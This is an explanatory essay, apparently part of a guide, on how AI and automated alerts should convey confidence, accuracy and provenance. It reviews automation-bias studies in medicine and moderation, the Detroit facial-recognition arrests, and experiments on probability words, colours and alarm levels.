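*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the published rates, assuming they apply to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40.

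| Radiologist's experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The less experienced radiologists would have scored higher by trusting the AI more, even though the middle columns look like clear evidence of over-trust. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. These radiologists got most of the ratings with wrong suggestions wrong, but they also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and more scepticism alone would not have fixed that.

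The experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images without the AI, so the gap between the middle columns may exaggerate the AI's influence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to real practice, because the system was simulated.

Researchers have since tested chatbots, with similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

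Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 85% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was presumably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. Today's models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot, and people may check a better model less often.

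In some tasks, experience helps people avoid trusting a wrong alert. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, including some where the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

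People also trust human advice too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without the AI label. A reviewer's mistaken approval could therefore mislead a receiver as badly as the software's original flag.

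### Moderators shown a verdict

Professional moderators seem harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with the rule they supposedly broke, and another third had the offending words highlighted and labelled. To imitate a fallible classifier, the researchers presented some harmless posts as violations and gave some real violations the wrong explanation. Each kind of error made up 10% of the posts.

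Neither display significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with errors, though the highlighting made them 7% faster. One reason may be that they hardly used the stated rule, which 80% looked at only when in doubt and 12% ignored. They could also read the whole post and knew their platform's policy well, so they didn't need the classifier to decide. The classifier was right about nine posts in ten, and the results may not hold for a much more accurate one, which would give moderators less practice at catching errors.

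People without that experience were easier to mislead. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) recruited 454 online workers to act as moderators. On posts with subtle prejudice, explanations written by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while those from GPT-3.5, an early language model, raised it by 2.4. The model's explanations were correct for only six of these ten posts. When it explained a prejudiced statement in one post as harmless, only 40% of workers who read the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation.

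### Experts who ignore good advice

Experts can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave AI predictions to radiologists reading chest X-rays (227 radiologists, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026). On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and overlooking that their own readings were related to the AI's.

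These two errors can push a doctor's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, and the AI flags the X-ray. Its flags are nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without, so a doctor who treated the flag as separate evidence would raise the chance to 90%. But the AI may be reacting to the same shadow that worried the doctor. If, among patients whose X-rays look the same to the doctor, flags are only twice as common in those with pneumonia, the flag should raise the chance to only 67%. A sceptical doctor who treated the flag as a third as strong as its record suggests would still arrive at 75%, which is too high.

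Doctors have underused chatbots too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who had access to a language model scored 76%, and those who didn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Which error is more common depends on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for over-trust came from paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, who had little reason to check the AI. Experts doing their usual work over-trusted the AI much less or not at all.

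People are therefore most likely to trust an alert too much when they have little information or experience of their own, when checking is difficult, and when the system has usually been right. Most of this applies to an officer on the way to a school. Someone who has a strong view of the case or remembers many false alerts is more likely to dismiss a correct one. A guard who receives 209 alerts a day, nearly all false, will probably trust them too little. If a reviewer removes most of the false ones, the same guard may start to treat every alert as confirmed, although about a third are still wrong. The experienced mammogram readers show that expertise protects people less when the system misses something, perhaps because there is no claim on the screen to dispute.

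Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether people in a workplace trust alerts too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* studied AI that radiologists used in clinical practice to find blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with it fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning it. To find out, a hospital has to check how often radiologists agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

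### Judging the case before seeing the alert

Forming their own view before seeing the AI's should protect people from being led by it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order with 70 US doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). One group used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other wrote down their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two.

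Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctors went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using ordinary references, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group was 8.9 points ahead. The AI's supposedly independent analysis also seemed to shift toward what the doctor had written, which would weaken it as a second opinion.

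The trial is not a good test of protection against wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant errors and the AI was usually better than the doctors. When the system is more accurate than the person, asking for the person's judgement first may just lead them to defend a less accurate opinion. Asking first makes more sense when the person has information the system lacks.

A reviewer can judge a case before learning what the software concluded, but receivers often can't, since the alert is what brings the case to their attention. A school could show its reviewer the camera image without the software's box or the word "gun", and ask what the person is holding. It could mix in ordinary images so that the question itself isn't a clue. This would take more of the reviewer's time, but it would help keep the reviewer's errors independent of the software's. In the running example, independence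 raised the share of correct alerts from 18% to 68%.

Withholding the AI's output when the AI is uncertain also makes people judge for themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led to more missed cases. People may take a missing prediction to mean that nothing is wrong, so the screen should show that the system has not reached a result.

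### Showing the case against the alert

Reviewers might also do better if they see arguments against a flag as well as for it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, with 450 people who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law a post broke. One group had no help, a second saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Everyone with AI help received correct output for one post and wrong output for another.

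When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides were more accurate than people who saw a single suggestion. They also chose provisions closer to the right one, especially when the AI had suggested a plausible near miss or a provision that was too broad. People who saw a single suggestion decided faster when it was right, but the reasons they wrote in their reports were no better than those written without help, and in some cases were worse.

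The participants were ordinary users, not trained moderators, and each judged only two illegal posts. The display still suits a moderator with a difficult post. Next to "contains a slur", it could add "may be quoting someone else in order to object". It is too long for an officer to read in a moving car, so a school would do better to use it at the review stage.

People can trust an alert too much even when it lists other possibilities. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, most with output from GPT-4. One version listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a brief justification for each. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% when GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis.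 The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format. But a ranked list with a reason for every entry gives the reader little evidence against the first one.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong alert more convincing

An explanation can show that a system has gone wrong, but people may still trust the system. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted a model's use of irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have been a strong hint to ignore it. But the biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and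 about nine points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. With a sound model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

More recent results are better, but not conclusive. When GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step, the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. However, some of the gain may have come from better answers rather than from the explanations, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where its answers were either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

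An explanation can make people more likely to agree with a wrong alert because it usually gives reasons for only one conclusion. A reader who already expects the alert to be right will find those reasons easy to accept. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can give people a false sense of understanding, particularly when they are hard to verify. Language models add to the problem because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

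A site can test whether its explanations help by comparing how often right and wrong alerts come with convincing ones. If 90% of both have a convincing explanation, the explanation is no reason to trust an alert more, and an alert with a 4.5% chance of being right still has a 4.5% chance. If 90% of right alerts but only 30% of wrong ones have a convincing explanation, the explanation raises that chance to about 12%. The explanation helps, but the alert would still be wrong almost nine times out of ten.

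The best explanations point to something the receiver can check quickly. Highlighting the words that triggered a flag helps a moderator, who can immediately check them in the post. A box around an object in a camera image helps a reviewer in the same way, provided the reviewer has first looked at the image without it. An officer on the way to a scene can't check a paragraph about why the model flagged someone as a threat.

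### Why "lead only" is not enough

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, but he was not the thief. Facial recognition software had matched his old driving licence photo to a frame from the shop's security video. The report of the match stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest.

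The detectives looked for more evidence by putting the photo of Williams in a line-up and showing it to a security contractor, who picked him out. But she had only seen the theft on the same video. Because the software searches for similar faces, it was likely to produce someone who looked like the man in the video, whether or not that person was guilty. Her choice added almost no evidence beyond the match. In 2023, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a match and a line-up.

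A disclaimer like this one appears on every match, so it cannot help a detective tell good matches from bad ones. It also calls for further investigation without specifying what would count as independent evidence. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed to a rule that police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone, or of a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

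Warnings can still do some good. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warnings about the AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. But those participants had only one task and weren't dealing with an emergency. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, much more preparation than a one-sentence warning on a screen, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

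A school could turn its own disclaimer into a rule that someone must look at the live camera or speak to staff near the student before anyone requests armed officers. The check has to use something other than the image that triggered the alert. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of the Detroit line-up, and the people responding would believe two sources had confirmed the gun when there was only one.

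## Choose words, numbers or levels to express confidence

In the running example, an alert has a 68% chance of being right if an independent reviewer has passed it. The table shows five ways to tell the receiver this. The range assumes the school has followed up about 320 similar alerts.

| Format | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Likely to be a gun" | Readers disagree about what "likely" means |
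| Percentage | "68% chance of a gun" | The receiver may not know whether 68% is enough to act on |
| Frequency | "About 7 in 10 alerts like this were real" | It sounds like a count of past alerts, even if it is a calculation |
| Range | "63–73% chance of a gun" | It takes longer to read and may not change what the receiver does |
| Level | "Red alert" | The receiver may think red describes the danger, not the probability |

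An alert should present a frequency as a past result only if someone has checked what happened after earlier alerts. The 68% in the running example is calculated from error rates and a base rate, so a school with no record of outcomes should write "we expect about 7 in 10 alerts like this to be real". If the school does have a record, "7 in 10" could be based on ten alerts or 10,000. "218 of the last 320 alerts like this were real" is only a few words longer and shows how much evidence there is.

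### How people interpret "likely"

Organisations that use probability words often define them. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, "likely" means more than 66%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared two intelligence scales, which defined every phrase differently. "Likely" meant 55% to 80% on the US National Intelligence Council's scale and 55% to 70% on the UK Defence Intelligence scale.

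A 68% alert is "likely" on all three scales, but ordinary readers set different boundaries for the word. Ho and colleagues used the answers of more than 300 Americans who had given their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase conveyed. Based on the best estimates alone, "likely" covered 45% to 65%, so 68% would count as "very likely". A method that used all three estimates put "likely" at 40% to 75%, so 68% would still count as "likely".

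The meaning also changes with the subject. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked people about sentences from US intelligence reports, and the average estimate for "likely" was 73%. An earlier study of climate reports, which they cite, found an average of 54%, only ten points above "unlikely". In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's phrases in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that the public generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In health, people take "very likely" to mean 84% on average, but answers vary widely between and within studies, according to the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

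These differences matter when two readings of a word fall on opposite sides of a threshold for action. In the running example, an armed response is better than a quiet check when the probability is above 49.5%. A principal who takes "likely" to mean 45% would check the camera, and one who takes it to mean 75% would call the police, even though both read the same alert and agree on how bad each outcome would be.

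Words for probability can also affect how people judge the evidence. The IPCC recommends describing low-probability outcomes with negative terms such as "unlikely" rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, in which negative terms made people think scientists agreed less about the finding. Negative terms also draw attention to reasons why something won't happen. For a 4.5% alert that deserves a check, "a small chance of a gun" is therefore better than "unlikely to be a gun". Both are true, but "unlikely" gives staff a reason to skip the check, while "a small chance" keeps their attention on what they need to rule out.

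### Put the number next to the word

If an organisation keeps using words and defines them in a manual or on a help page, most readers won't look up the definitions. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the official US range for that term. For example, an answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% overlap by 53%, because they share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together.

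| How people could find the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No definition | 32% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 40% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up ever used it. In the 24-country climate study, readers clicked on a link to the definitions one time in eight. Putting the range in brackets also helped in that study, but it raised the overlap only from 18.5% to 33.6%. This may be partly because the panel's scale defines "likely" as anything above 66%, which includes everything that is "very likely".

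An alert that uses both a number and a word should put the number first, as in "68% chance (likely)". The European food safety guidance *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to choose outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it, as they did with the word alone. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow a word's numerical range when the data allow, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

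Another option is to define each word by how people already use it. Ho and colleagues took definitions based on the American answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. With the better of their two methods, half of the British readers' estimates fell within the defined range, compared with 27% for the panel's own definitions. The Australian figures were 45% and 25%. About half of the estimates still fell outside the defined range, so better definitions don't remove the need for numbers.

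Some professionals object that numbers look more precise than the judgement behind them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers such as "1/10" after its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first because readers might think someone had calculated the numbers scientifically. They got used to the practice, and the unit's manager reported that it drew more attention to the analysts' judgements. The objection applies less to an alert system whose probabilities come from a record of past alerts.

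### Can people without training use a percentage?

Psychologists have documented many mistakes that people make with probabilities. Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington has used weather forecasts to test whether only specialists should see them. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes one of the laboratory's experiments, in which 304 students each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

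Every student saw a forecast temperature, and most also got additional information. One group saw a percentage ("20% chance"), another saw a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), and a third saw advice from a decision aid that applied the 17% rule. The table gives results for the students who started with the more accurate forecasts. The second column shows the average expected loss per night beyond that of the best possible strategy.

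| Forecast | Extra loss per night | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.8 |

People without training made better decisions with probabilities than without. Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well, so a designer can choose between "68%" and "about 7 in 10" based on the available space and whether the record supports a count.

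The advice hardly helped, although following it every night would have been the best strategy. On average, students stopped following it after three nights, probably because most nights when it recommended salting did not freeze. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained either the calculation behind the advice or why it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust. In a third, students who got both advice and a probability did better than those who saw only the temperature. This supports sending both, but no group saw the probability without the advice, so we can't tell how much the advice added.

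Probabilities had one serious drawback. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw probabilities salted the roads less often than students who did not. Thirty-four students described using a probability as their cut-off, which averaged about 31% in the percentage group and 27% in the frequency group. Only two of the 155 students who had seen probabilities mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Even students who saw both probabilities and advice left the roads unsalted on more than half of the nights in the 17% to 23% range.

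An alert that justifies action at a low probability may mislead people if it shows only the probability. A safety assistant who sees only "4.5% chance of a gun" may reasonably think it can wait. "4.5% chance of a gun. Check the camera for anything above 2%" adds the threshold for acting. None of LeClerc's groups saw both the probability and the threshold, so the experiments did not test this wording, which is inferred from the students' mistakes.

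### Trust after false alarms

Giving a probability might also protect trust. If an alert gives a 68% chance that there is a gun, the receiver can expect about one in three such alerts to be false alarms. A single false alarm then doesn't contradict the alert, whereas it would if the alert had stated that there was a gun.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with the road-salting game and a new group of students. This time the best threshold was 20%, at which 64% of the decision aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms. In LeClerc's dissertation, students followed this advice more closely when it included the probability of frost. Their average expected loss fell from $1,050 a night to $991, which closed almost half of the gap to the best possible result of $920. Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, a difference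 that could be due to chance. Across all the thresholds in the experiment combined, the increase in trust was smaller but statistically significant.

Raising the aid's threshold to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. This result is a weak argument against reducing false alarms, because the change only lowered the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%. The independent reviewer in the running example lowers it from 95.5% to 32%.

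Probabilities may also fail to restore lost trust. In the first experiment, they did not significantly improve decisions or trust among students who started with the less accurate forecasts, even after the forecasts got better. A site should therefore include probabilities from the first day, rather than add them after staff start complaining about false alarms.

### What a colour conveys

Colours are quick to see, which makes them attractive for urgent alerts. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues) tested colours in a task with rapid updates. In the task, 489 students followed 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecasts, and decided whether and when to shelter from a tornado. At each update they marked on a line from "impossible" to "certain" how likely a tornado was to hit their home. The table shows how far they overestimated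 that likelihood when the true chance was between 25% and 40%.

| Format | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Single percentage | 18 points |
| Range ("25%–40%") | 25 points |
| Colour and range | 34 points |
| "Warning" | 34 points |
| Colour (orange) | 42 points |

People who saw only an orange bar placed the chance at more than 65% on average. Every format led people to overestimate, perhaps partly because the line had no numbers on it, but colour alone led to the largest overestimates. Adding the range to the colour reduced them, though they were still larger than with the range alone. Across all the storms, ranges did about as well as single percentages, so the extra number did not seem to confuse people even when forecasts changed quickly.

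The students also confused probability with severity. The researchers had told them that every storm would bring equally strong winds, yet the colour group's ratings of expected damage varied more between forecasts than any other group's. A teacher who gets a "red" gun alert could similarly think that someone is shooting, when the school only meant that the object is probably a gun.

Trust and decision quality were highest with percentages. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two other experiments in which probabilities improved understanding and trust but colour-coding caused several misunderstandings. Any colour in an alert should therefore show what to do, and a number should give the probability.

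### How many levels an alert needs

A likelihood alarm uses several levels to show how probable an event is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. People did a tracking task while watching four numbers and judging whether they came from a "signal". A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers found that these alarms could improve performance on both tasks and help people divide their attention, without necessarily adding to the demands on it.

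The Berlin group that studied the cry-wolf effect later used its simulated chemical plant to compare alarm systems with two, three or four levels, counting the green "ok" signal as one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk assigned each of 44 students to one of these systems. The three systems detected faults equally well, and each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. Students could repair a container or leave it, but could not check it first. They lost two points for repairing a sound container or leaving a faulty one.

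| System | Signal | Share right | Alerts | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |

Students made fewer mistakes with more levels. They had no other information about a container, so the table implies roughly 22 needless repairs and 13 missed faults with two levels, 10 and 12 with three, and nine of each with four. Wiczorek and colleagues confirmed the fall in needless repairs but found no significant difference in missed faults. This limits the benefit for safety work, where a missed fault usually does more harm than a needless repair.

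The students with four levels seem to have reduced them to two. They treated yellow almost like green and acted on most of the amber alerts. This makes sense because they had only two possible actions, so they needed only one dividing line, at 50%. A simple alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages* by adding a two-level alarm with a higher threshold. Both this alarm and the four-level system helped people tell real faults from false ones better than the original two-level alarm did. People also missed the fewest faults when using the higher-threshold alarm. The alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did, but people presumably made up for this by acting on more of its alerts. In an earlier Berlin study, people responded to only about 70% of alarms that were right 43% of the time, but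 to 99% of those that were right 88% of the time.

A middle level is therefore most useful when people can respond to it differently, such as with a quiet check. The running example shows how this could work without a reviewer. The bell curves used earlier to calculate the effect of a higher threshold also give the share of real cases among high, medium and low scores.

| Score | Alerts a day | Share right | Best action |
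|---|---|---|---|
| High (red) | 12.5 | 54% | Armed response |
| Medium (amber) | 36 | 5% | Quiet check |
| Low | 160.5 | 0.6% | Nothing |

Treated as one group, the 209 alerts each had a 4.5% chance of being right, so each seemed worth a check. When they are split by score, about 160 fall below the 2% threshold and aren't worth sending. Staff would have 36 alerts a day to check instead of 209, and the high-scoring ones would go straight to an armed response. Staff would also miss about one real case a day among the low-scoring alerts. A school that would not accept this has given too little weight to missed cases and should lower its threshold for a check.

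The middle action must also be quick enough to be worth taking. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) let people check whether alarms were right. When they made checking more burdensome, alarms with several levels were no better than simple ones. If amber means "check the camera" but the camera takes five minutes to load, staff will probably start treating amber as either red or green.

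### Which accuracy figure to show

Vendors often quote sensitivity and specificity, which are easy to mistake for the chance that an alert is right. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three kinds of figure in an experiment with 60 students in Michigan. The students kept simulated drones on course and, on a separate screen, searched the drones' photographs for a person. A detector helped with the search, but checking it meant switching screens, which took time from flying. Each group saw only one kind of figure. The table shows the results for the less reliable of two detectors.

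| Figures shown | Values | No check when the detector was silent | Combined score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts and of silences that are right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Share of all signals that are right | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |

When the detector was silent, it was right 92% of the time, so it made sense to keep flying. Most students who knew that figure did so. Those who saw sensitivity and specificity checked far more often than they needed to and flew worse as a result. Their combined scores across both detectors were significantly lower than those of the other two groups.

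The figures made no clear difference to how students responded to alerts. Students in every group checked most of the less reliable detector's alerts, partly because flying was boring, as some told the researchers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reliance than about compliance. The researchers also did not tell students how common threats were, which students needed to know to use sensitivity and specificity.

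The students who saw overall accuracy scored about as well as those who saw the share of alerts and silences that were right, but this would probably not hold for rare events. Threats appeared in 30% of the experiment's trials, whereas only one case in 1,000 is real in the running example. The system in that example is right in 98% of cases because nearly all are harmless and unflagged, but only 4.5% of its alerts are right. Labeling an alert "98% accurate" would therefore badly mislead people, even though the figure is correct for the system overall.

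A system's accuracy when it sends no alert can also make it look better than it is. In the running example, the system is right 99.995% of the time when it sends no alert, but a detector that never sent one would be right 99.9% of the time. An alert should give the chance that it is right, and the instructions that staff read beforehand can explain that the system misses about one real case in 20.

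### Confidence in AI output

If a language model writes the alert, readers may judge its confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. For every model and type of question, people's confidence was much further from the models' actual accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The standard explanations did not help people judge which answers were likely to be correct.

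Those models are now old, and some newer ones estimate their own accuracy much better. But a better estimate does not help the receiver if the screen doesn't show it, or if the text around it sounds certain. Readers may also add their own overconfidence to the model's, which Michael and colleagues measured.

Asking the model to hedge is easy, but it relies on words that people interpret very differently. When a model writes "this is likely a weapon", "likely" has no official definition. A hedge can also be too weak, as the dispatcher's "appears" was in the police simulator. A school could instead have its software insert a calibrated percentage and a fixed phrase, and have the model describe only what is visible in the image.

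Experiments suggest that confidence scores help only modestly. Realigning the AI's scores brought a small benefit in the 2025 card game, and low scores can do harm. In the 2026 mammogram study, some readers passed over areas that the AI had scored at 35%. If the scores were anything like probabilities, 35% was a strong reason to investigate. Those readers may have made the same mistake as the students who left the roads unsalted, and treated a number well below 50% as reassurance.

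A prediction set lists every answer the system cannot rule out, such as "handgun, phone or wallet", so a reviewer can see that the system is unsure and what else the object might be. Conformal prediction can make the set include the right answer at a chosen rate, say 98% of the time. But the 98% is an average over all images. Out of 10,000 images a day, 200 sets could leave out the true object, and all 200 could be among the day's 209 alerts without violating the guarantee. A buyer should therefore ask how often the sets include the right answer among alerts, as with calibration.

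People may also ignore most of the list. Radiologists often chose the first of GPT-4's five ranked diagnoses even when it was wrong, and a prediction set can look much like that ranked list. Alphabetical order might make people less likely to favor the first entry, but it would also hide which answer is most probable. It is therefore more suitable for a reviewer who can look at the image than for an officer who cannot.

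### A rule for choosing

The designer should start with the number of actions the receiver can take. If there is only one, such as going to look, the system should send an alert whenever that action is worthwhile, and extra levels add nothing. If there are two or three, each can have its own level, named after the action. If the confidence needed to justify acting varies from case to case, as it does for a doctor treating patients with different needs, the receiver should get the percentage.

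How much an alert can include depends on how long the person has to read it. Someone with seconds needs the action first, then a single number. Someone with a minute or more can also use the thresholds for each action, and a range if it crosses one of them. A range of 63% to 73% would not change the decision to send an armed response, so it can be left out of the alert and kept in the record. A range of 40% to 89% could change that decision, so the person deciding should see it.

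How much explanation an alert needs depends on the recipient's training. Staff who get the same alert every day can learn what its levels mean, as long as those meanings don't change. A person who gets one alert a year will not remember a colour code and needs a full sentence. The examples below use the invented thresholds from earlier for the nurse and the moderator, and an invented probability for the daughter.

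| Receiver | Time and training | Possible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer on the way to a school | Very little time, few such alerts | "Confirm before acting. About 1 in 3 alerts like this is false." |
| Nurse on a ward | Some time, regular training | "Amber: repeat the blood test. 15% chance of sepsis." |
| Moderator with a queue | Some time, knows the policy | "35% chance of a banned insult. Demote above 29%, remove above 50%." |
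| Daughter with a sensor in her father's flat | Some time, no training | "Possible fall. About 1 in 20 alerts like this is real. Ring your father now. If he doesn't answer, ring his neighbour." |

The officer's alert gives the share of false alerts because the officer already expects a gun and needs a reason to look for other explanations. The daughter's alert puts a low probability next to a clear instruction so that she doesn't take "1 in 20" as a reason to do nothing.

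## Say where the alert came from and who has checked it

"About 1 in 3 alerts like this is false" is an average. An officer could often judge a particular alert more accurately by knowing which camera took the picture, how long ago, and whether anyone has looked at it since. These details, called the alert's provenance, affect how much the officer should trust the alert. They also show what is still worth checking and who might know more.

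### Six useful details

| Detail | Example | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or data | "Camera 14, east entrance" | Look at the same spot from another camera |
| System and version | "Gun detector 3.1, threshold lowered on 2 May" | Set aside habits learned under the old settings |
| Time | "Image taken 10:42, alert sent 10:49" | Judge whether the person has moved on |
| Human check | "A reviewer saw one still image" | Choose a check that nobody has done yet |
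| What was not covered | "No camera in the car park" | Look there in person |
| Contact | "Control room, extension 210" | Ask whether the alert still stands |

Few receivers need all six in the message. The version can usually stay in the record, but staff who know the system well should hear when it changes, because a new threshold affects how often its alerts are right. An officer in a car needs the place, the time, the human check and the contact.

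Knowing where an alert came from can change how much weight a doctor should give it. One Duke doctor suspected that Sepsis Watch calls were coming after blood cultures had already been ordered. If the alert had listed "blood cultures ordered at 14:10" among its main reasons, the doctor could have seen at once that it was partly based on a decision already made.

The times in alerts need care because systems often record when they detected something rather than when it happened. Garrett Discovery, a digital forensics company, gives an example from reports of child abuse images. Suppose a file has been in someone's online storage since February 2022, and the storage company first recognises it in January 2025, when it receives an updated list of known images. The report will give January 2025 as the time of the incident. An investigator who took that as the time of the crime could look for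 the wrong person.

"Reviewed by staff" is the vaguest of the usual phrases. The reviewer may have watched the live camera or glanced at the still image that fooled the software, and may have confirmed a gun or merely failed to rule one out. A second look at the same image adds much less than an independent check. A school guard could therefore receive this:

"Possible gun, camera 14, east entrance, 10:42. A reviewer saw one still image and could not rule it out. Nobody has checked the live camera. Control room: extension 210."

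### Grade the source and the claim separately

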